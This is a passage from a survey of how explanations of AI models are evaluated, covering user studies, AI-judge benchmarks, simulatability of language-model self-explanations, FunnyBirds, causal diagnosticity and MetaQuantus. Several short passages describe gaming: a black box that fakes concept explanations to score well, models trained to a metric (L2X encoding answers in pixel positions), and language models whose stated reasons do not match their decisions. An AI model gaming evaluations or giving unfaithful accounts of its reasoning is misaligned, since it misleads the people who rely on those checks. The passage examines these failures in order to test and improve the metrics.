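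Automatic metrics may miss this kind of problem. For GradCAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and three standard scores for how well a heat map locates the object.

### Reusable study designs

In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where researchers designed experiments that others could reuse. They distinguish perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can measure, from observed understanding, which requires a task with right and wrong answers. Measuring both shows whether users overestimate how well they understand. They also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They recommend checking that an explanation is technically correct before testing it on people.

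In their most detailed design, nurses must decide which of ten patients gets the only free bed in intensive care. Each nurse first chooses alone, then sees an AI's ranking and makes a final choice. One group sees only the ranking. A second also sees what would have to change for one patient to rank above another, and a third sees which features drove the ranking. The AI's top choice is right in 80% of cases.

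Comparing a nurse's first and final choices shows what the AI's advice changed. If a nurse switches from a wrong choice to the AI's correct one, the reliance was appropriate. Rejecting a correct recommendation is underreliance, and following a wrong one is overreliance. A nurse who copied the AI every time would be right in 80% of cases, so blind trust could score well on average accuracy. Stumpf and colleagues therefore plan to report results separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. Researchers could run the same experiment with a self-explainable model by replacing the two explanation types with prototypes or concept scores.

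Another design includes a concept bottleneck model from the start. Medical experts correct a classifier that sorts tumour images into five types, two of which are easy to confuse. Only some of the experts see explanations. The researchers then retrain the model on the corrected labels and measure its accuracy on new images. Like the coloured-square experiment, this tests whether explanations help people repair a model, but it includes a comparison group.

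Stumpf and colleagues suggest 20 images with 3 errors, because more errors might destroy the experts' trust. With only three errors, an expert could catch 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them, and the result would depend heavily on which three images the researchers picked. Retraining on three new labels would also be unlikely to change the model measurably if these images were the only source of corrections. Giving each expert a different set of images would make the result less dependent on any three images and provide more corrected labels for retraining.

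In a third design, job applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs judge whether a hiring system is fair. The design relies mainly on questionnaires, but Stumpf and colleagues also want to measure actual understanding, because an explanation can seem helpful to people who have misread it. They note that crowdworkers could plausibly stand in for applicants, but hiring managers would be harder to simulate.

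### CBX-Bench: preferences between concept explanations

For CBX-Bench, their benchmark for concept models with different vocabularies, Karadag and colleagues measured which explanations people preferred. They took 100 photographs from each of three datasets, one of birds, one of a broad range of objects and one of scenes. They produced explanations for each photograph with LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite. Annotators, mostly students, saw two explanations at a time and chose the more useful one or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Each photograph had three comparisons, and three annotators judged each comparison, for a total of 900 comparisons and 2,700 judgments.

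Karadag and colleagues merged the two kinds of tie into one answer. After this, all three annotators agreed on 283 comparisons (31.4%), two agreed on 508 (56.4%), and all three differed on 109 (12.1%). Random clicking among the four original options would produce unanimous answers 15.6% of the time after the merge, so these annotators' standards overlapped only weakly.

To score further models without new annotators, Karadag and colleagues use a council of five AI models that can read both images and text. Each judge rates one explanation at a time from 1 to 9. If sⱼ is the rating from judge j, the explanation's score is

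q = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 5) / 40,

which runs from 0 to 1. Ratings of 6, 7, 5, 8 and 4 add up to 30 and give a score of 0.625. A model's benchmark score is the average over 100 photographs. Asking judges to compare two explanations directly worked less well, because swapping their order changed the preferred model in 17.2% to 33.2% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

When Karadag and colleagues counted only clear human preferences, the council matched 70.7% of them, compared with 50% for random rankings. With ties included, it matched 56.9%, compared with 34.9% by chance. An individual annotator matched the consensus in about 79% of the comparisons that had one. This figure is inflated because the annotators' own votes helped form the consensus, but the council still seems to be a weaker guide to the majority view than a single person would be.

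Karadag and colleagues also selected the council using the same data that produced its results. They compared 21 candidates: five single judges and two ways of combining them, each on three rating scales. They picked the council because it agreed best with the clear human preferences, and they don't describe testing it on a separate set of judgments, so the 70.7% is probably a little too high. The same way of combining judges reached 67.3% on both other scales, so the selection probably doesn't explain most of the advantage over chance.

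The treatment of ties may matter more. When only clear preferences count, a judge is wrong every time it gives both explanations the same rating. Single judges probably do this often, but the council's totals, each the sum of five ratings, are less likely to be equal. This could explain much of the council's lead over its best member, which matched 63.3%. When ties count as possible answers, that member matches 57.5%, slightly more than the council.

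The sample is also smaller than the figure of 900 comparisons suggests. The percentages for clear preferences are consistent with 210 matches in 297 comparisons, from 99 photographs for which all three comparisons had a clear winner. The council matched 83.3% of clear preferences on photographs where the annotators were unanimous, but judging by the published breakdown, that figure could be based on as few as 24 comparisons.

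### What the CBX-Bench score measures

The annotators and the AI judges see the photograph, its true class, the model's prediction and up to five concepts with their contributions, but not the model's computation. If a "red wing" score actually separates two red-winged species, a judge still sees a bird with red wings and the words "red wing", and so has good reason to approve. The judges' instructions include a criterion called "Concept Faithfulness", but it covers whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", which is a matter of plausibility. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a top rank doesn't prove an explanation is fully faithful.

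The display can also hide how much of the evidence it leaves out. Karadag and colleagues rescale the five largest contributions to add up to one. If those five supply only 3 of the 30 points in a class total, the display looks the same as if they had supplied all 30. This favours models that use many concepts, such as LF-CBM.

To get a score for a new model, developers submit its predictions and concept contributions, which the council judges. Someone could exploit this with a black box that predicts the species and then looks up that species' field marks in a bird guide. The listed concepts would be relevant and varied, and would probably score well, even though none of them had influenced the prediction.

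The explanation scores measure something other than accuracy. On the object photographs, V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy of five models (84.10%) and the lowest explanation score (0.371). CaBM, which classifies an image from a written caption, had the highest score (0.737) with an accuracy of 75.12%. On scenes, the scores of the three models ranged only from 0.582 to 0.605, so their order might well have been different with another 100 photographs.

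### Do AI judges respond to the explanation or to the name?

The CBX-Bench prompt tells judges that they are rating a concept bottleneck model, but not which one. In *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), each prompt names both the explanation method and the type of model. The judge, the language model GPT-5.4, rated explanations of models trained on tables of data, such as customer records. It scored eight qualities from 1 to 7, including clarity, transparency and faithfulness, while playing one of four roles, from machine-learning developer to end user. The five explanation methods were all post-hoc, but the same procedure could rate self-explainable models.

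Explanations of logistic regression, a simple linear model, scored 1.57 points higher for transparency and 0.81 points higher for faithfulness than explanations of a neural network. But the judge has no access to the model itself. One example prompt identifies the model as logistic regression and lists three sets of changes to a customer's record that would reverse the prediction. Such a list shows almost nothing about how either kind of model works internally, so if it received a higher transparency rating for one of them, the most likely reason would be the model's name.

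Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues attribute the gap to real differences between the models. Linear models are easier to understand, but a judge that had learned this from textbooks could produce the same gap without using the explanation. An evaluator could distinguish the two possibilities by swapping only the model names in the prompt, but they don't report such a test. It would be particularly important for self-explainable models, since a judge might give higher scores for the phrase "inherently interpretable".

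The name of the explanation method could have a similar effect. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, was rated 2.23 points higher than LIME for faithfulness. But across SHAP and LIME explanations, the faithfulness ratings correlated at only −0.127 with a test that removes the most important features first and measures how much the output changes. The ratings correlated much more strongly with measures of stability (0.66 to 0.75). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. The same pattern would appear if the judge simply favoured SHAP.

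They also compared the judge's ratings with those of 48 people and found a correlation of 0.693. This was calculated from 32 pairs of average ratings, one for each of four explanations on each of eight qualities. Because it mixes the qualities, the correlation can be high even if people and the judge disagree about which explanation is clearest, as long as both give higher marks for clarity than for helping users act. The correlations for single qualities range from 1.00 for transparency to −0.89 for helping users act, but each is based on only four explanations.

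AI judges don't always agree with each other. For overall interpretability, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with those of Claude Opus 4.7 but only 0.18 with those of Mistral Small 4, and Claude's and Mistral's ratings were practically unrelated (−0.02). The three judges agreed more on faithfulness, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.71. This may be because they read the explanations in the same way, or because they share assumptions about the named models and methods.

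### Simulatability and the normalized gain

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. A prediction, unlike a preference, can be checked against what the model does. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) contrasts simulatability with faithfulness using the example of a model's raw weights, which describe the computation exactly but are almost useless to a person trying to predict an output.

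The evaluator has to ask people to predict the model's output on a new input without showing them the explanation for that output, because the explanation may reveal the answer. For example, anyone who reads "the nearest prototype is a cardinal" can guess that the model predicted a cardinal.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a score for language models that explain their own answers. These aren't self-explainable models, but the score needs only a model, an explanation and an observer. The procedure has four steps:

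1. The model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The evaluator picks a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A second language model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. It sees the original question and answer both times.
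4. The evaluator compares the guesses with the first model's real answer.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, explanations raised the predictor's accuracy from 72.53% to 81.81%, which is 9.28 points out of a possible 27.47, or a gain of 33.78%. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor.

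Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 11.03% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37% | 81.19% | 36.51% |
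| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 82.05% | 34.72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 28.38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62% | 79.68% | 28.38% |

Every model had a positive overall gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%, but gains varied widely between tasks. The mean gain was 42.8% for diabetes cases and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, where Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%. For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even with the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained its choice to go straight on as following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

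Some of the unpredictability comes from models answering the same question differently at different times. For Qwen 3 32B, Mayne and colleagues measured a gain of 35.6% and estimate that a perfect predictor could reach at most 77.8%.

### Does the gain measure faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, but most of it apparently came from a sensible account of why anyone might give a particular answer. In one experiment, they replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations gave a higher gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the five families, the replacements achieved 88% to 95% of the original gain. The small advantage of the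 original explanations is some evidence that models have information about their own decisions.

The choice of similar cases can also make an unfaithful explanation look faithful. Suppose a bird classifier recognises herons by the water behind them, but its explanation mentions long beaks. In ordinary photographs, long beaks and water usually appear together, so the explanation leads to good predictions. The mismatch would show only when the two appear separately, as in a photograph of a heron on dry land. Mayne and colleagues use real cases to avoid unnatural inputs, but features that usually occur together may then remain hard to separate.

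An accurate explanation can also have a negative gain. Suppose an observer knows that the toy model puts the input (0.2, 0.3) in class A, and correctly predicts the model's class for 6 of 10 new inputs. The observer then learns that the nearest prototype was A1, at (0, 0), and wrongly concludes that inputs far from A1 belong to class B. For example, (0.2, 0.9) is far from A1, but the model puts it in class A because A2 is nearby. If the observer then gets only 5 right, the gain is (0.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or −25%. An observer who sees all four prototypes and the nearest-prototype rule can get all 10 right, for a gain of 100%.

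The measured benefit also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The normalized gains are 34% and 23%, so results from different predictors aren't interchangeable even after normalizing. However, the ranking of models by how helpful their explanations were was largely the same across predictors.

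### Applying the gain to prototypes and concepts

The formula would work unchanged for a prototype or concept model, but the experiment would have to change. The observer would need to be a person or a model that can interpret images, and it might also recognise the birds. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, an ornithologist can predict 85% of its answers by naming the species, without knowing how the classifier works. Evaluators could recruit people who don't know birds, or include so many of the classifier's mistakes that knowing the species isn't enough to predict its answers.

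When the observer is an AI, its instructions also matter. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which reuses the normalized gain, instructs its predictor to forecast the other model's behaviour instead of answering the question itself.

Similar cases are harder to find for images than for rows of a table. For a concept model, an evaluator could look for photographs whose labels differ in one or two concepts. But in Koh and colleagues' bird data, all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so photographs with different labels always show different species. Editing a photograph to recolour only the wings would isolate wing colour, but the edited image might be unlike the model's training data.

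The answer format must also change, because the heart-disease question has two possible answers and a bird classifier may have 200 classes. Evaluators could ask whether the model will give the new photograph the same class as the first. They should then compare observers with a rule that always answers "the same". Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Explanations may therefore help partly by making predictors less inclined to expect a change, which requires no insight into the model's reasons.

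Finally, the experiment needs an equivalent of the outsiders' explanations. A third group of observers could see prototypes from a different model that had predicted the same species. If they predicted the first model as well as the people who saw its own prototypes, then those people would have learned about the birds from the prototypes, but nothing specific about the model.

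## Testing the metrics against known answers

A metric can be perfectly reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. In the toy model, a change of scale alone made the diversity score nearly perfect. We can tell that this score is misleading only because we know the toy model completely. Nobody knows a trained image network that well, so the metric itself needs to be tested on a case where the evaluator already knows at least part of the answer.

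*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) calls this meta-evaluation. It distinguishes between reliability, meaning that a metric gives similar results under similar conditions, and validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. A kitchen scale that always adds 50 grams is reliable but not valid. Validity is harder to check because it requires a correct answer to compare with. Researchers have tried to create such answers by building images from parts they control, or by altering a model so that they know which of two explanations is true of it. A simpler approach is to check only reliability.

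### Birds built from parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) assembled cartoon birds from a neutral body and five kinds of part. Four beaks, three sets of eyes, four sets of feet, nine tails and six sets of wings allow 2,592 combinations, and 50 of these, drawn at random, serve as the species. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary from image to image. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

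Because the birds are three-dimensional models, an evaluator can render the same scene again without the beak. Removing things from a photograph usually produces an input unlike anything in the network's training data, which made several earlier deletion tests hard to interpret. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by removing between zero and five parts from each bird in half of the training set, so that the training data includes birds with missing parts. They train the network to spread its prediction evenly over every species that fits the remaining parts.

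Explanations come in different formats, so the benchmark converts each one into importance scores for the parts. For a relevance map, a part's score is the total relevance inside it. For ProtoPNet, each prototype's box gets the prototype's similarity score times its class weight, and adding up the boxes gives the part scores. Hesse and colleagues then compute three main scores, each from 0 to 1.

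Completeness combines several checks on the parts that the explanation marks as important. Keeping only those parts should preserve the prediction, removing them should change it, and together they should be enough to identify the species. These checks count for half of the score, and the other half rewards explanations that leave out parts the model doesn't need.

For correctness, the evaluator removes one part at a time and records how far the class score falls. If ρ is the rank correlation between these falls and the explanation's part scores, then over N images

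correctness = 1/2 + (1/2N) Σ ρ.

Suppose removing the wings, tail, beak, feet and eyes lowers the class score by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the explanation ranks them correctly except that it puts the tail above the wings. The correlation is 0.9 and correctness is 0.95. A random order would have an average correctness of 0.5.

Contrastivity tests whether the explanation changes with the class. If a bird shares its beak and feet with one species and its tail and eyes with another, the explanation for each species should highlight the parts the bird shares with that species.

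The four self-explainable models in the benchmark are BagNet, ProtoPNet, B-cos and X-DNN. Training B-cos aligns its layers' weights with the relevant input. X-DNN is an ordinary network with the constant terms removed so that its relevance maps have an exact formula. The last row of the table shows an ordinary network explained with Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel as a blank image gradually turns into the real one.

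| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B-cos | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| X-DNN | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary network did better than two of the four self-explainable models, so a self-explainable design didn't guarantee a good result. The order of B-cos and X-DNN is uncertain, because the mean changed by up to 0.039 when Hesse and colleagues retrained models, though they did this only for post-hoc methods. BagNet's lead over ProtoPNet is far too large to be due to retraining.

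ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52, so its explanations tended to rank the parts in the wrong order. Hesse and colleagues blame poor localisation and similarities that make little sense to people. The conversion from boxes to part scores may also contribute, and they advise caution when comparing different types of explanation. ProtoPNet scored well on tests that kept only its highlighted parts (0.91) or removed them (0.92), but it scored 0.58 for leaving out irrelevant parts. Its boxes are often too large. Of 1,000 highlighted patches, 18.5% contained four or five of the bird's parts, while 26.3% contained none. Only 510 shared a part with the prototype they supposedly matched.

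In HIVE, the study with crowdworkers, ProtoPNet and BagNet helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones about equally well. The two studies used different birds and asked different questions, but a metric validated against one could easily fail against the other.

The overall mean is also misleading, because it counts metrics that don't apply to LIME as if LIME had failed them. LIME marks regions as important or unimportant without ranking them, so it has no part scores, and the benchmark records its correctness and contrastivity as zero. Its mean is therefore about 0.3, even though its completeness is between 0.86 and 0.91.

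### What the label needs and what the model uses

We know which parts are enough to identify a species because we know how the birds were made, but we don't know which parts a particular network used. Hedström and colleagues point out that synthetic datasets in general have this limitation, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would provide truly correct explanations.

In FunnyBirds, a network can often identify a species from more than one set of parts. With 50 species drawn from 2,592 combinations, the tail, wings and beak together identify a species about 81% of the time, and so do the tail, wings and feet. A network could rely on the beak while its explanation highlights the feet. The check for sufficient parts would give this explanation a perfect score, because it compares the explanation with how the data was generated. Running the network again with only the highlighted parts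 could expose the mistake.

The correctness score does run the network, but removing parts one at a time works best if each part contributes separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model of this kind and that the real one may differ. By the same arithmetic as before, the remaining four parts still identify the species about 86% of the time without the tail and 96% of the time without the eyes. When the remaining parts are enough to identify the species, removing any single part would leave an ideal classifier's probabilities unchanged. The network's raw class score can still fall, and the benchmark ranks parts by the size of that fall, but this ranking may reveal little about which parts determine the decision.

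This may be one reason no method scored above 0.79 for correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest two others: existing methods may be bad at conveying relative importance, or a relevance map may be too simple to describe what the network does.

FunnyBirds evaluates explanations, but it can also help test other metrics. An evaluator could compute any other faithfulness score for the same networks and check whether it ranks them in a similar order. A score that ranked ProtoPNet far above BagNet would be suspect unless the evaluator could justify that ranking. Agreement would be weaker evidence for a score than disagreement would be against it, because these networks learned from cartoons with missing parts, and photographs of real birds could pose different problems. Hesse and colleagues recommend using natural images as well.

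### Pairs with a known winner

An experimenter can also change the model instead of controlling the data. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this with language models, giving one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

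A faithfulness metric should give the faithful explanation a higher score. The share of pairs for which it does so, with ties counted as half, is its causal diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

If a metric ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 20 and gets 20 wrong, its diagnosticity is 0.70. Random scores would give 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics on four tasks, in which models check facts, complete analogies about cities and countries, count objects of a given kind, and answer questions that require several steps. Four of the metrics alter the explanation and measure the effect on the answer. Filler Tokens replaces the text with dots, Early Answering keeps only the first third, Adding Mistakes inserts errors, and Paraphrasing changes the wording. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced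 the explanation. The simulatability metric measures how well a smaller model predicts the answer with and without the explanation.

The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order, on three of the tasks. The CC-SHAP figures are for explanations that the model reads before it answers.

| Metric | Fact checking | Object counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
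| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler Tokens was the most reliable metric and beat chance on every task with both models. Several established metrics scored barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Simulatability stays near 0.5 mostly because it records only whether a prediction succeeded, so it usually gives both explanations the same score. Filler Tokens likewise fell from 0.828 to 0.500 on fact checking with Qwen when it was modified to record only whether the answer changed.

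All of this depends on whether the edits worked. In the main experiments, an edit is a sentence added to the model's prompt, which the model could ignore. For fact checking, the answer gives some evidence of whether the edit worked, since a model that ignored it should say that Rihanna is a singer. The answers in the other three tasks don't give this evidence because the correct answer is the same with or without the edit.

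Zaman and Srivastava therefore check whether the edited model assigns a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the models had already learned the real capitals too well. Zaman and Srivastava call the main analogy results unreliable. These results include the highest and lowest values overall, 0.939 for CC-SHAP with Gemma and 0.318 for the same metric with Qwen.

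The results also depend on the scoring rules. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures and concluded that all the tested metrics often failed to beat chance. Filler Tokens scored only 0.280 on fact checking with Gemma, compared with 0.893 in the published version. Counting each tie as half a success could have raised 0.280 to at most 0.64, so something else must also have changed. One likely change is in how the test scores cases where damaging the explanation makes the model more confident. The published paper counts these cases against the explanation and notes that this choice has a large effect.

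Another faithfulness test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) warn against relying on such tests alone, because an explanation can leave out the hint's words and still be faithful.

### Would this work for prototypes?

The rankings of these metrics probably don't apply to image models, because replacing text with dots or paraphrasing it has no direct equivalent for a prototype such as a patch of a wing. The method of testing metrics against known answers is easier to transfer. Prototype models even have an advantage here, because an experimenter can edit the prototypes directly.

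The toy model and its reduced version without A2 and B2 are such a pair. For the input (0.2, 0.9), the faithful explanation is A2 in the full model and A1 in the reduced one. Suppose we measure faithfulness by how close the displayed prototype is to the input. The squared distance is 0.05 for A2 and 0.85 for A1, so A2 scores better in both models. This is correct for the full model and wrong for the reduced one, so the metric's diagnosticity is 0.5. Any metric that ignores the model must get 0.5 when each pair of explanations is tested on both versions, because it ranks the same explanation higher both times.

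Deleting a prototype tests only the last stage of a real network, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. Planted features, such as the coloured squares in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, could test more of the network. An experimenter would first have to confirm that removing the squares changes the predictions, since the squares could predict the label without the model using them.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the method also requires a metric that can grade one supplied explanation at a time. That rules out many scores for prototype models. The unused share and the diversity score describe a whole set of prototypes, and Huang and colleagues' stability score requires the model to produce a new explanation after noise is added.

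### Small changes and destructive ones

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a framework for testing metrics when no correct answers are available. It assumes that a good metric should react very little to a minor change and strongly to a disruptive one. A change is minor if the model's predicted class stays the same and disruptive if the class changes. They apply both kinds of change to the input and to the network's weights. They multiply each weight by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 for a minor change or 2.0 for a disruptive one.

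Suppose a metric rates three explanations of one image at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. After a minor change, the ratings are 0.76, 0.78 and 0.61. The first two explanations have swapped ranks and only the third has kept its rank, so the metric scores 1/3. After a disruptive change, the ratings are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.20. All three should have fallen but only two did, so the metric scores 2/3.

MetaQuantus also compares all the ratings before and after each change with a statistical test. The test produces a p-value, which is low when the two sets clearly differ. If the average p-value is 0.60 for minor changes and 0.10 for disruptive ones, the scores are 0.60 and 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The metric's overall score is the average of all four numbers:

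(1/3 + 2/3 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.625.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics for post-hoc relevance maps. The first two rows below show results for two faithfulness metrics on ImageNet photographs, averaged over changes to the input and the weights. Faithfulness Correlation compares the relevance of removed pixels with the change in the output, and Pixel-Flipping removes pixels in order of relevance. The other rows show approximate values for three useless metrics, calculated from the formulas.

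| Metric | Minor: similar ratings | Minor: same ranks | Disruptive: different ratings | Disruptive: lower ratings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same rating every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| The original class's probability, whatever the explanation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

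In this setting, there is good reason to distrust Faithfulness Correlation because it is hard to tell apart from random numbers. A metric whose output never changes scores slightly higher, much as an explanation that never changes gets a perfect stability score.

The last row shows that a metric can score high without measuring the quality of an explanation. This metric ignores the explanation and reports the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, so it would give a perfect explanation and a blank one the same score. Tiny changes barely affect it, and a disruptive change almost always lowers it because the model then predicts another class. It would therefore beat all ten metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested on ImageNet. They state that their framework assesses reliability and can't establish validity.

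Using p-values causes a further difficulty. When two sets of ratings differ only by chance, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A sound metric with slight random variation will therefore score about 0.5 in the first column, where 15 of the 20 ImageNet results lie between 0.45 and 0.60. This means even a good metric could hardly reach the ideal overall score of 1, and Hedström and colleagues observe that none did.

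MetaQuantus was designed for relevance maps, but its basic idea, that a metric should stay stable under minor changes, also works for prototypes. Rescaling the toy model counts as a minor change, and the Davies–Bouldin index passes this test but the entropy score for diversity fails it.

### Metrics with the same name

If several metrics of one quality agreed, evaluators could worry less about which to use. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups of similar methods. They found no consensus on which metrics to use, and the 30 earlier reviews they list don't share a set of qualities to measure. One review uses faithfulness, robustness and complexity, while two others use a scheme of 12 properties. Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. Huang and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that a prototype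 corresponds to the same body part, while Monke and colleagues use it to mean that retraining produces the same prototypes.

Metrics meant to measure the same thing can contradict each other. Hedström and colleagues applied several faithfulness metrics to three explanation methods for a digit classifier. One simple method ranked first or last depending on the metric.

FunnyBirds shows a milder version of the problem. Its completeness and correctness metrics both concern faithfulness, but their rankings of seven post-hoc methods on a vision transformer have a correlation of about −0.1. RISE, which hides random regions and measures how the output changes, ranked first for correctness but second to last for completeness. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a method can find the right parts and still get their order of importance wrong.

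The language-model experiment provides stronger evidence because the correct answers are known. On fact checking with Gemma, Filler Tokens had a diagnosticity of 0.893 and Adding Mistakes had 0.427, so they must have given different verdicts on at least 46.6% of the pairs. Without the correct answers, we couldn't tell which metric was more accurate. Agreement between them wouldn't show that they were right either, because two metrics that both feed a model strange inputs could make the same mistake.

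### When models train for the test

A metric that passes all these tests can still stop working once developers train models to score well on it. Training favors whatever raises the score most easily, which may not be a better explanation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure becomes less informative when people make it a target.

A developer could raise the completeness score in FunnyBirds by making the model worse. An explanation that highlights everything passes the checks for keeping and removing important parts, but Hesse and colleagues included a penalty for highlighting irrelevant parts, which would lower its completeness to about 0.5. But if the network depended slightly on every part of the scene, including each background tree, no part would be irrelevant, and the same explanation would score nearly perfectly without being any more informative.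 To catch this, the benchmark includes a separate score for how little a model depends on background objects.

L2X is trained to predict accurately from a small selection of the input, which is very close to what a sufficiency test measures. For an ordinary model, high accuracy from a few selected pixels would be good evidence that those pixels matter. But L2X has been documented encoding digits in the position of a single selected pixel. Because its training rewards accuracy achieved this way, a high score is not good evidence that the selected pixel matters in the original image.

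Cases are harder to judge when training for a test may have brought a real improvement, as it may have when Sacha and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to reduce its misalignment. An evaluator could train ProtoPNet the same way on FunnyBirds and then test its boxes by removing parts outside them, a kind of change that the training never used.

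## Designing a fair comparison between models

Even a sound metric covers only one quality, so anyone comparing two models has to pick several metrics and decide what to do when the results conflict. Many researchers pick from Co-12, a list of twelve properties that Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) proposed in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how their field tests explanations. They argue that interpretability consists of these properties, which a model can have to different degrees, and is not simply present or absent. Of the papers they examined that introduced an explanation method, one in three evaluated it only with chosen examples, and one in five tested it with users.

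| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations, even after retraining |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well the explanation separates one outcome from another |
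| Content | Covariate complexity | How complex the features in the explanation are |
| Presentation | Compactness | The size of the explanation |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate probabilities |
| User | Context | Its relevance to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | Its agreement with what people already know and believe |
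| User | Controllability | Whether users can interact with it or change it |

The list has no separate entry for coverage, which matters a great deal for prototypes. Researchers who use the same list may also measure different things. For example, *EXCODER* (2026), which evaluates explanations of time series, scores coherence by how well different explanation methods agree. Two methods could agree perfectly and still contradict what cardiologists know about heartbeats.

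*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) adapts the list to models such as ProtoPNet. Some of its advice is specific to prototypes. To test whether a picture of a car tyre shows what the prototype detects, an evaluator has to mask all the visible tyres, because the prototype will still match if three of the four remain. Masking patches in the order the explanation ranks them should then lower the score faster than masking them in a random order.

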